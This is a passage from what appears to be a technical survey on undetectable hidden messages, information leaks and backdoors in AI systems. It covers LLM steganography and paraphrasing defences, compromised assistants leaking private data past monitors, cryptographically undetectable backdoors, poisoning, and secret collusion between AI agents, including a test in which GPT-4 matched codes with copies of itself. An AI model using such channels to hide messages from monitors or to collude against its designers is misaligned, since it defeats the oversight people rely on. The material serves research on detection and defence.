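A message hidden without a key leaves no statistical trace only if it already looks random. Standard computer text stores each English letter as eight bits, the first of which is always 0. If a sender wrote these bits as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, the first of every eight choices would be "big". After ten letters, a monitor would have seen "big" in all ten of those positions, which happens by chance once in 1,024 times.

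Ryabko and Ryabko's scheme is undetectable even without a key if the message is indistinguishable from random bits. Anyone who knows the scheme can extract the bits, but can't tell whether they are a message or noise. However, a sender would usually make the message look random by encrypting it, which requires a key.

Against an active monitor, the key can be longer than the message. Wang and Moulin's general construction uses the key to shuffle the positions of the symbols, which requires about 8,500 bits for 1,000 symbols. If each symbol has one of two equally likely values, a different construction needs about 500 bits when the monitor alters 11% of the symbols.

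Reusing a key can make hidden messages detectable. If the sender hides two ordinary English messages with the same key bits, every eighth choice will match between the two texts, whereas in texts without hidden messages those choices would match only half the time. Real schemes avoid running out of key by stretching a short one with a pseudorandom generator, but the guarantee then holds only against monitors with limited computing power.

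### Rewording the text

Messages hidden in the choice of words are fragile. The receiver has to reconstruct the probabilities at each token, and these depend on all the preceding text. Even when the text is unaltered, decoding can fail because the receiver's software may divide it into different tokens than the sender's did. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) found that this mismatch spoiled between 5% and 10% of 128-bit messages on three open models.

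Paraphrasing is a natural defence against hidden messages that no monitor can detect. A trusted program rewords the text before passing it on, which can destroy the message. Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* that imperceptible changes to the text completely destroy messages hidden by existing methods, but they also present schemes designed to survive paraphrasing.

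A paraphraser can replace "large" with "big", but it has to keep the meaning for the text to stay useful. A sender can therefore still use any randomness in the meaning, and the most it can hide falls from the entropy of the text to roughly the entropy of its meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) tested signals carried by meaning on four open models answering mathematics and science questions. The signals carried only about 4 to 6 bits per piece of reasoning. At 0.3 bits per token, the wording of a 1,000-token piece could carry about 300 bits, so paraphrasing would still cut the leak by a factor of 50 or more. But 40 to 60 pieces of reasoning would be enough to leak a 256-bit key if every bit got through.

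After ordinary paraphrasing, messages carried by meaning survived better than those carried by keywords in every combination of model and test, though some bits were lost. Zhou and May did not check whether a monitor could tell the altered reasoning from normal reasoning, so these messages may well be detectable.

They also tried a paraphraser aimed at the specific kind of signal being used. The share of messages that arrived intact was 58 to 72 percentage points lower than with ordinary paraphrasing. Unlike ordinary paraphrasing, this requires the defender to know where the message is hidden. The remaining option is to stop the models from writing out their reasoning. In the three models Zhou and May tested this way, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and by 28 to 43 on the mathematics.

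## Influence that normal-looking messages can conceal

A monitor compares the distribution of its observations with the expected distribution. But harm may depend on how those observations relate to facts outside the monitor's view. Suppose somebody tampers with a smoke alarm that normally sounds about once a month, so that it sounds just as often but never when there is smoke. A log of the alarms would look normal, and only someone who also knew when there had been smoke could tell that anything was wrong.

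Perfectly hidden messages rely on the same gap, because the text keeps its usual distribution and only its relationship to the secret changes. An adversary can also exploit the gap without a shared key, and sometimes without an accomplice.

### False reports about the world

Franzmeyer and colleagues define an illusory attack as one that falsifies what an agent observes. The adversary reduces the agent's reward as much as it can while keeping D(P‖Q) within a limit ε, where the divergence is measured over everything the agent observes and does. If ε is zero, the attack is perfectly undetectable.

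The earlier example has two situations, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent earns 1 on average with no attack, 0 if the adversary always misreports the situation, and 1/6 under the most harmful undetectable attack. If the wrong action earns nothing, the right action must earn 2 in the first situation and 1/2 in the second.

An adversary that always misreports is easy to catch. After 20 episodes, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to only about 0.13. An undetectable adversary has to keep the reports at their usual frequencies, which leaves it a single number x to choose:

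| True situation | Agent sees "first" | Agent sees "second" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | 1/3 − x | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 − x | 1/3 + x | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The agent observes only the bottom row, which is the same for every x from 0 to 1/3. Its average reward does depend on x:

2x + ½ (1/3 + x) = 1/6 + 5x/2

Honest reports give x = 1/3 and a reward of 1. If the adversary drew its reports at random, ignoring the true situation, x would be 1/9 and the reward 4/9. The most harmful choice is x = 0, which gives a reward of 1/6.

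The adversary can't push the reward down to zero. The second situation occurs two thirds of the time, and the agent must also see "second" two thirds of the time, so the agent must see "second" in the second situation at least a third of the time. If both situations were equally likely, the adversary could swap every report, and the agent would earn nothing while still seeing each report as often as before.

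The total variation between attack and no attack is zero here, yet the harm is 5/6. This doesn't contradict the bound H × TV, which assumes that the monitor's record shows the harm. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent can't rely on a separate, trustworthy reward signal after deployment. If the agent could see its rewards, the first unexpected zero would reveal the attack.

When a task has many steps, an undetectable attack must also preserve how each observation depends on the previous ones and on the agent's actions. This isn't always possible. For example, if the agent always starts in the same state and nothing is random, any false observation is one that could never occur normally.

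Franzmeyer and colleagues produced perfectly undetectable attacks in four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They scored attacks by how much they reduced the agent's reward, with 100% being roughly the most harm any attack did. The undetectable attacks averaged 57%. A standard attack that didn't try to avoid detection averaged 87%, but an automated detector caught it nearly every time.

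Making the agent more robust hardly helped. Adding random noise to its observations lowered the undetectable attacks' score only to 53%, and after the agent was trained against simulated adversaries, the score was 64% or 65%. A reading that the adversary couldn't falsify did help, provided it was informative and the agent had learned to use it. In the balancing task, a true reading of the pole helped more than one of the cart.

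### How much private data can leak

The same reasoning applies to an agent that sends messages instead of receiving them. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) describes a personal AI assistant that can read its user's emails and health records and hands routine tasks to another agent in the cloud. If an adversary has compromised the assistant, its messages might depend on whether the user has a particular diagnosis, without mentioning the diagnosis.

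Pandey and colleagues consider a passive monitor that reads every message leaving the device. They give it the frequency of each private record, a description of how an honest assistant would behave, the attacks to expect and the exact distribution of the messages actually sent. The only thing missing is a trusted record of which private facts lay behind each message.

Let S be the private facts and Z the message. The leakage is their mutual information, I(S;Z). If the monitor has confirmed only that the messages have their usual distribution, the leakage can be anything from zero to

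H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z)

where the minimum is over all couplings of S and Z. The minimum-entropy coupling that gives the best perfectly hidden message also gives the largest leak here.

Suppose the private fact is a fair bit, and an honest assistant sends message A two thirds of the time and message B one third, whatever the bit is. The honest assistant leaks nothing. The sender that leaks the most while keeping those frequencies has this joint distribution:

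| Private bit | Message A | Message B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

A receiver who gets message B knows that the bit is 1, which is one bit of information. Message A makes it 75% likely that the bit is 0, which gives the receiver 0.189 bits of information. The average per message is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.189, or 0.459 bits. The formula gives the same answer, since H(S) is 1, H(Z) is 0.918 and the joint entropy is 1.459. A receiver who knows the sender's behaviour can guess the bit correctly five times out of six.

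If the sender behaved this way half the time, at random, and honestly the other half, it would leak only 0.093 bits. The monitor would see message A two thirds of the time in all these cases, so no test on the messages could tell the cases apart. Pandey and colleagues relate this to the refinement paradox in computer science, in which a program can satisfy a specification that allows secure behaviour and still give secrets away.

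The leak needs no key, because the private bit already looks random to a monitor that doesn't know it.

The maximum is less than one bit because the honest sender sends one message 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3. For the message to reveal a fair bit perfectly, the honest sender must use some set of messages exactly half the time, and no such set exists here. Free text offers so many possible messages that the probabilities of some set usually add up to very nearly half.

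The limit grows faster than the number of rounds. If the sender handles two independent private bits in two independent rounds, the limit is 1.099 bits, compared with the 0.918 bits that proportional growth would give. If the sender can see both private bits before writing either message, the limit is 1.394 bits.

A monitor that sees both rounds can check the messages against each other, so the sender has to preserve the distribution of the entire conversation. This makes it harder to keep leaking a fact that never changes, such as a diagnosis, because the monitor can detect the repetition, but the sender may need to leak such a fact only once.

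In this model, watching the receiver doesn't help the monitor detect influence, because a fixed receiver's actions depend only on the message. This argument doesn't cover receivers whose behaviour the monitor can test.

### When an audit settles the leakage

A monitor that checks only the overall distribution of messages can determine the leakage only if either the private facts or the message never varies, in which case the leakage is zero.

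A stricter audit also checks how the messages depend on the task. Pandey and colleagues divide the private facts into R, which the task requires, and N, which it doesn't. They suppose that the monitor knows the exact joint distribution of R and the message, and that it matches the honest one. The receiver then performs the task exactly as well as it would with an honest sender. Even so, the total leakage can lie anywhere between

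I(R;Z) and I(R;Z) + C

where C is the most the message could leak about N, worked out separately for each value of R and then averaged.

Suppose the assistant sends each incident report to one of 16 equally likely repair teams, and each report also contains a private bit unrelated to the choice of team. An honest message names the team and uses one of two equally likely wordings, chosen arbitrarily. The team name conveys 4 bits about the report, and the wording conveys none. If the private bit determines the wording instead, the message leaks 5 bits in total. Even a monitor with a record of the correct team for every incident couldn't detect the difference.

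The audit determines the total leakage if and only if, for every value of R that can occur, either N or the honest message has only one possible value. This means that once the task is fixed, either there is nothing left to leak or the honest message cannot vary.

A few exceptions may be tolerable. If 15 of the 16 teams had a fixed message and only the last allowed a choice of wording, the private bit could leak at most 1/16 of a bit per message on average. But a language model that writes freely usually has some choice in every message, so this kind of audit will almost never settle whether free text leaks private information.

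### What the monitors caught in a test

The theory allows for an adversary that matches the honest distribution exactly. Pandey and colleagues tested how close a real one might come by giving a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 64 invented incident reports to route to 16 destinations. The reports contained administrative details that routing didn't require, and the model had instructions not to mention them. Two kinds of dishonest sender tried to leak one bit of these details.

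The first sender chose among the model's ordinary responses. The receiver recovered the private bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and 98.6% of incidents still went to the right destination, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. The second sender reproduced the honest distribution for each route almost exactly. With this sender, the receiver recovered the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and routing was as accurate as before.

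The table gives the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen leaking sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A monitor that guesses at random would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Sender that chooses among responses | Sender that preserves the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Checks layout and length, one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Checks how unlikely the text is, one message | 0.496 | 0.495 |
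| Knows how the first sender chooses, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows how the first sender chooses, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the private bit and the code, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The general-purpose monitors failed against both senders. The monitor that knew how the first sender made its choices did well against that sender, given enough messages, but was of little use against the second.

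How well any monitor can detect the first sender depends on the honest model. Pandey and colleagues consider the case where the private bit is fair and an honest message is equally likely to match it or not. They prove that the total variation distance between leaking and honest messages is then at most the distance between the honest joint distribution of bit and message and the one in which the two are independent. The leak is therefore detectable only to the extent that honest messages already reveal the bit.

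In the test, 18.8% of honest messages stated at least one administrative detail despite instructions not to. The resulting total variation between honest and dishonest messages was about 0.189, which limits any monitor's score on a single message to 0.671, so the 0.645 in the table is close to the best possible. If the honest model had followed its instructions perfectly, the dishonest sender would have been undetectable, so making an honest model more discreet can make a dishonest one harder to catch.

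The experiment used one small model with an artificial secret and a simple task, so the detection rates may not apply to other systems. The monitors also had advantages that a real monitor would probably lack, including access to the exact tokens the model generated and its probabilities for them under all 64 reports.

### Giving the monitor the private facts

Giving the monitor the missing facts can make these leaks detectable. In the example of the two wordings, a monitor that knows the private bit can check whether it matches the wording. The two always match if the bit is leaking, and match half the time if it isn't. If the bit varies independently from message to message, a monitor that raises the alarm after ten matches in a row never misses a leak, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,024. In the routing test, the monitor that knew the bit and the code caught every batch of 16 leaking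 messages, with false alarms on 2.9% of the honest batches.

This partly answers the objection, but it has drawbacks. The monitor now holds the health records it was supposed to protect, which gives an adversary another place to steal them from. A monitor on the user's own device would not send the records elsewhere, but it would have to withstand whatever compromised the assistant. The monitor also needs a reliable record of which facts go with which message. Ordinary network logs don't record which files an assistant consulted before it wrote a message, and a compromised assistant could misreport them.

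Detection also requires knowing what relationship to look for between the messages and the private bits. Any given rule for reading one bit from each of 16 honest messages has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the private bits. A monitor that tried a million rules would therefore find about 15 perfect matches by chance. Twenty more messages would eliminate nearly all of these, so searching many rules requires only modestly more data if the private facts keep changing. If the fact is a diagnosis that leaks only once, the monitor has only one bit to compare, which would match by chance half the time. Collecting more evidence would require comparing many users, and therefore access to many people's diagnoses.

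A sender and receiver who share a key can hide a leak even from a monitor that has all the private facts. Pandey and colleagues show that, in the balanced case, the sender and receiver can use a fresh secret bit for each message to keep the joint distribution of private facts and messages exactly as it would be with an honest sender. The monitor can then determine I(S;Z) perfectly and still learn nothing about the leak, because the receiver combines the message with a key that the monitor doesn't have.

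The harm from false reports can't be hidden this way, because it comes from the reports being false. Under the worst undetectable attack in the example with two situations, the agent's information is wrong two thirds of the time. If somebody checked one report in a hundred against the truth, they would have a 99% chance of finding a false one within about 690 reports. A record that includes the true situation shows the harm, so the bound H × TV applies again.

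### Passing on only what the task needs

The condition for a conclusive audit suggests another defence, which is to remove the freedom to word the same message in different ways. Pandey and colleagues did this by placing a trusted program, which they call a canonical interface, between the sender and receiver. The program read each message exactly as the receiver would and passed on one of 17 fixed strings, one for each of the 16 destinations and one for messages that named no valid destination.

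The receiver's decisions can't change, because it reads the same destination from the fixed string as from the original message. The two readings agreed in all 57,344 comparisons. But the receiver recovered the private bit from the first dishonest sender only 49.95% of the time, down from 100% and no better than guessing.

The code may simply have stopped working, and a cleverer one might survive. Seventeen strings can convey up to 4.09 bits, so the small number of strings doesn't by itself prevent a leak. The stronger guarantee comes from accuracy. When the sender names the correct destination, the string contains nothing else, so the sender can signal only by naming a wrong one. If it does this with probability ε, and the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each correct destination, the string can leak at most

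2ε bits

about the private bit beyond what the correct destination reveals. In the test, 115 of 8,192 messages led to a wrong decision, or 1.4%, so the limit was 0.028 bits per message. Allowing for sampling error raises it to 0.033. No way of decoding the strings could have recovered the bit more than 51.4% of the time. The same formula applies to a sender that shares a key with the receiver.

For private data of any kind, Pandey and colleagues give a looser limit of h(ε) + ε log₂ 16, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. At an error rate of 1.4%, the limit is 0.163 bits per message. Leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would then take at least 1,570 messages, if the tasks had nothing to do with the key. In free text with 0.3 bits of entropy per token, nine messages of 100 tokens could be enough.

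These limits depend on the error rate, which a dishonest sender can raise. If 10% of incidents were misrouted, the limit on the private bit would rise from 0.028 to 0.2 bits per message. The operator therefore has to check a sample of decisions against the correct answers. The check requires knowing R for those cases but not N, so it is less intrusive than giving a monitor all the private facts.

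The interface resembles Lampson's way of stopping a program from leaking information through its bill, which is to have the customer, not the program, calculate the amount. It goes further than paraphrasing, which changes a message's wording but leaves whatever freedom the sender has to choose its meaning.

The method can't hide what the task itself reveals. If an assistant books an appointment at a cancer clinic, anyone who sees the booking can infer a good deal about the diagnosis, however plain the message's format. The timing and number of messages may also carry information, as machine load did in Lampson's example. The method works only when the receiver needs just a few fixed fields. An agent that drafts contracts or explains a bug to another agent needs free text, which Pandey and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover.

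## Monitors with limited computing power

Total variation accounts for all possible tests, including those no computer could finish running, but real monitors have limited time. If every effective test takes too long, an adversary can depart far from the reference behaviour without anyone being able to detect it.

### Evidence nobody can compute

Suppose an honest source sends a million fair coin tosses. An adversary replaces them with the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, so the total variation is practically 1. If every seed gives a different sequence, D(Q‖P) is 999,872 bits. A monitor with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and check whether any produces the sequence it received. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying them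 all would take about 11 trillion years.

An adversary is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. The advantage is 1 − α − β, the margin by which a test beats guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter n, which is often the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows. Statistical undetectability is stricter because it requires the total variation to be close to zero, so it covers tests of any running time.

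Computational guarantees rest on assumptions, the most basic being that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since no known method quickly recovers the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Most of modern cryptography would fail if one-way functions didn't exist. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators, digital signatures and pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

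### Hiding messages by sampling

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) apply this definition to hidden messages in *Provably Secure Steganography*. Their monitor, like Cachin's, has all the information except the key, and it also chooses which messages the sender will hide. They prove that if one-way functions exist, and the sender can draw samples of what it might ordinarily say next, some scheme can hide messages from every efficient monitor. An efficient monitor that detected the messages could also break the pseudorandom function the scheme uses. The theorem covers any kind of communication that stays unpredictable enough.

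The sender doesn't need to know any probabilities, because it draws ordinary messages until one encodes the right bits under the key. The theorem therefore applies to a program that can only ask a model for finished answers. Computational security may also remove the need for a shared key. *Public Key Steganography* points out that in frameworks like Cachin's, two parties with no shared secret cannot communicate securely.

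Again, each extra hidden bit doubles the search, so hiding k bits in one message takes about 2^k samples. Hopper and colleagues prove that no scheme designed to work on every channel can do much better. Their proof uses a channel where every ordinary message obeys a secret rule, which nobody can work out from t samples but anyone can from slightly more. A sender that has drawn only t samples will almost certainly break the rule if it makes up its own message, and a monitor that has drawn slightly more will notice. The sender therefore has to send one of the t messages it drew, and that choice conveys at most log₂ t bits.

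Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, prove a similar exponential bound for a broader class of schemes. They also present a scheme that essentially matches it, whatever the entropy of the channel. For a 256-bit cryptographic key, the cost is roughly as follows:

| Hidden bits per message | Samples per message | Messages needed | Total samples |
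|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 1 million | 13 | 14 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7 | 7.7 trillion |

A patient sender can therefore leak a key with relatively few samples, but leaking a terabyte of weights at 10 bits per message would take 800 billion messages and about 820 trillion samples. The bound doesn't protect against a compromised server, which can read the model's probabilities and use nearly all of the text's entropy without searching through samples.

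Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs hold only if the sender can sample perfectly, which requires going back to the same point in a conversation and drawing again independently. A person probably can't do this, and a monitor could exploit the imperfect sampling. A language model comes much closer, because resending the same prompt gives a fresh draw.

They also argued that secure steganography is impossible without one-way functions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, report that a later scheme disproves this because its security depends on no unproven assumption. But that scheme doesn't run in polynomial time, so it is little use to a sender with limited computing power.

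### Flaws planted in a model

The firm that planted a backdoor in the bank's loan model also relies on the monitor's limited computing power, because the bank has to find the backdoor without the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems about such backdoors in 2022. The first concerns black-box access, where the monitor can query the model but can't look inside. If one-way functions exist, an adversary can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, meaning that no efficient monitor can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. Even after seeing some doctored inputs, no one can make new ones without the key.

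In the second theorem, the monitor has white-box access, meaning it has the complete model, including its weights, and the training data. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, a method called random Fourier features. No efficient monitor can tell a backdoored network from an honest one if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The adversary follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anyone who sees an input before and after the adversary alters it can work out the key.

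Undetectability still limits the harm on ordinary inputs. If an efficient program can measure that harm, it can serve as a test, so the adversary can raise the average harm by at most a negligible fraction of the maximum. The backdoor avoids this limit because the doctored inputs that trigger it practically never arise by chance. It also defeats attempts to certify that a model resists small changes to its inputs. If any training method produced perfectly resistant models, an undetectable backdoor could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from them but that fails near every input.

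Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, question how much power the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as effectively as the backdoor's doctored inputs. The owner therefore gains little that an outsider couldn't get, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

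Their own theorem covers deep networks and holds even against monitors with unlimited computing power. The key lets its owner change any input substantially while leaving the output almost unchanged. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs match anywhere near as closely. This gives less control than the loan backdoor, because the owner can make outputs nearly match but can't choose what they are.

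The theorem requires a first layer of random Gaussian weights that compresses n input numbers to m and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, or about 1% if the layer compresses a million numbers to 100.

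A simple test comes close to this limit. It sums the squared weights in the first layer, since planting the backdoor slightly lowers the expected sum. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their method on images of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 numbers to 256. A strong backdoor in a layer of that size would lower the sum by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to bring α + β down to about 0.84. A monitor with a hundred independently backdoored models could bring it down to about 0.04. The theorem therefore gives an adversary much more assurance when it backdoors one model with a highly compressing first layer than when it backdoors many models like the one in the demonstration.

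In separate tests of a single layer, the backdoors were far stronger than the theorem covers. In one case, the planted change to the input moved the layer's output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three algorithms that lacked the key found a change that moved it by 0.03. Backdoors this strong are statistically detectable. They may still be computationally undetectable, but Bogdanov and colleagues leave this open.

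### Which models and which training

The theorems differ in what the adversary can control and which models they cover. The last row is a 2026 result for image classifiers from *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues.

| Result | Adversary controls | Models covered | Monitor sees | Limit on the monitor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | The finished model | Any classifier | Answers only | Negligible for efficient tests |
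| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Random numbers in training | One hidden layer, random features | Everything except the key | Negligible for efficient tests |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Everything except the key | About √(m/n) for all tests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The finished weights | Image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | All the weights | Shrinks to zero at an unstated rate for efficient tests |

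None of the white-box results in the table covers an ordinary language model, whose layers all change during training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe other work that extends white-box backdoors to language models, but it uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. It also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models do not.

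To keep the trainer from controlling the random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly so that only one server has to be honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more computation than running it. This works when the customer is buying only computing power, but it is much harder when the customer is also paying the trainer to decide how to train the model.

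### What counts as a clean model

The training procedure specifies the distribution of honest weights for a network with random first weights, but an ordinary pre-trained classifier has no such known distribution. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a benign model. Their backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a hidden pattern. They prove that telling the two models apart is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many coordinates.

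They defend the choice by arguing that a detector should judge a model by its behaviour. The noised models give nearly the same answers as the benign one and contain no backdoor, so a sound detector has to pass them. If it can't distinguish the noised models from the backdoored ones, it has to pass the backdoored ones too.

This argument is fair for a monitor that must clear every harmless model. But the reference behaviour is what a monitor would see with no adversary, and honest developers don't normally add noise to finished weights. A website that distributes models could reject any model with signs of such noise and rarely turn away an honest developer. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare backdoored models with ordinary published ones.

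The experiments raise another doubt, because some backdoored models were less accurate than the clean ones. On photographs of house numbers, one type of network classified 94.3% of ordinary images correctly before the attack and 85.2% on average afterwards. The noise alone made almost no difference to accuracy. On 10,000 test images, chance would typically shift the measured accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, so anyone who knew the clean model's accuracy could detect many of these backdoored models just by measuring theirs. The three specialised detectors in the study had an average advantage of only 0.12.

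This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks become very wide and gives no figure for any actual size. The attack did less damage to another architecture, the vision transformer, whose accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A buyer who had never seen the original model might not notice a loss that small.

### When the adversary controls only the data

An outsider who slips examples into the training data has much less control than the trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an adversary with a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The rule can affect training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

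Kaneko's proof treats training as a way of learning the rule for which inputs are triggers. If the trained model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the adversary can't install it this way.

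Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the adversary used 10,000 trigger examples. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models classified new inputs correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models did so 85% to 93% of the time. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had partly memorised the training examples for this harder rule but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

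The defender's main difficulty is getting the labelled triggers. In another test, the rule required a trigger to contain secret strings, up to ten of them. The defender used an existing search method to propose possible triggers and watched how the backdoored model responded. This worked well for rules with up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. If an adversary uses its trigger only once, the defender may have almost nothing to learn from.

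The result is compatible with undetectable backdoors. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and a defender with thousands of known triggers already knows that something is wrong. It also excludes adversaries that tamper with the weights or the random numbers, whereas the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues allow such tampering. But it does show that poisoned labels alone can't give a backdoor the protection of a cryptographic key against a defender with enough examples.

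### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Their methods only query the model, so the defender doesn't need access to its weights. Whether the methods work depends on the correct answers to the task, which the adversary doesn't control.

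The methods use random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to any question can be worked out from the answers to random questions. Suppose the correct answer to a question x is f(x), where f is linear. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To find f(x) without asking the model about x, the user picks r at random, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, each question by itself is completely random, whatever trigger x contains.

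If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x is a trigger. Repeating the process five times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to less than 1 in 10,000. The user only needs to know that the model is usually right on random inputs, which they can check with ordinary testing.

A less demanding defence assumes that similar inputs usually have similar correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's outputs. If the bank randomly varied the requested loan amount by up to $500, a trigger in the last two digits would stop working, but one that changed the amount by $5,000 might still work. Adding more noise would stop larger triggers but make ordinary decisions less accurate. An adversary that knows how much noise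 the bank uses can also design a trigger that still works.

Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an adversary can rewrite any network, without changing its answers or greatly increasing its size, so that standard training leaves it unchanged. A user who checked the weights would notice that they hadn't changed, but the backdoor would remain. Choudhary and colleagues retrained their backdoored models on 1% of the clean training data. The trigger's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% in one case but stayed at 99% or higher in two others.

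The strongest of these defences needs a task whose mathematical structure makes it possible to recover the right answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. No known rule does this for loan decisions or for most of the tasks people give to language models.

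## Collusion between models

A hidden channel works only if its sender and receiver cooperate. In Lampson's story, the program's owner arranges this by writing the program, but two AI models might arrange it themselves. Motwani and colleagues call it secret collusion when agents use such a channel to coordinate against the system designer's rules. It requires a motive, a channel, and a shared key or convention for reading the messages.

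### Motive, channel and convention

Motwani and colleagues use a simple scoring model to explain why agents might collude secretly. An agent gets points for doing its main job, such as making money on investments, and for meeting certain conditions, such as not committing fraud. If collusion helps with the job, and agents lose points for it only when they get caught, then secret collusion scores higher than honest work, which scores higher than open collusion. Training favours whatever scores well, so it can lead to secret collusion even if the agents have no wish to deceive anyone.

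Suppose an agent earns 10 points by following the rules and 15 by colluding, and loses 20 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches collusion with probability p, the average score from colluding is 15 − 20p, which is higher than 10 whenever p is below 25%. If the monitor catches 1% of cases, the penalty would have to be more than 500 points for colluding to score worse than following the rules. The penalty also gives colluding agents a reason to hide, since without it open collusion would score as well as hidden collusion.

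Agents that write to each other in free text have a channel for hidden messages, because even low-entropy text can hide some bits. To use it, they have to agree on which features of the text carry the message and how to read them. They may be able to agree without communicating, much as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. When Motwani and colleagues tested GPT-4, it chose the same simple code as a copy of itself about 56% of the time, and the same complex code about 16% of the time. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so current models can probably do better.

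Messages that are harder to detect also require a shared key. But Schroeder de Witt reports that Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2026 that agents with no shared secret can agree on a key while a monitor with limited computing power reads everything they write, if their messages are unpredictable enough.

A secret key shared by the agents also makes it hard to train them not to collude. An operator could penalise any statistical link between an agent's messages and the information it should keep private. But masking the information with the key removes that link, so the penalty is zero however much leaks. Motwani and colleagues conclude that such training is generally intractable when the agents' shared knowledge is large or unknown.

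### Why a cap on leaked bits may not cap harm

When a channel can't be closed, Lampson's advice was to limit how much it can carry. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not limit the harm if the sender and receiver can reason about what to send. He calls this the strategic confinement problem, and his argument has five steps:

1. The customer can't close the channel. In his version of Lampson's story, she can check that the bill is plausible but not that it is exactly right. She can still cap the total leak at the capacity of one bill times the number of bills.
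2. The service and its owner can reason, and they share a good deal of knowledge about the world.
3. Some fact in the confidential data takes very few bits to state but would do great harm if the owner learned it, and both parties know that this is the fact that matters.
4. Their shared knowledge therefore settles what the message is about, which uses none of the channel's capacity.
5. The channel only has to carry the answer, which may be a single bit.

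Schroeder de Witt thinks AI agents built on language models generally fit this description. Nobody can fully specify how they will behave, outsiders usually can't predict the conventions they learn, and sufficiently capable agents can build channels that are hard to detect.

Suppose an AI assistant handles a million patient records of 10,000 bits each, and one patient in a thousand has a particular diagnosis. Whether a given patient has it is a fact with an entropy of

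−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.0114 bits

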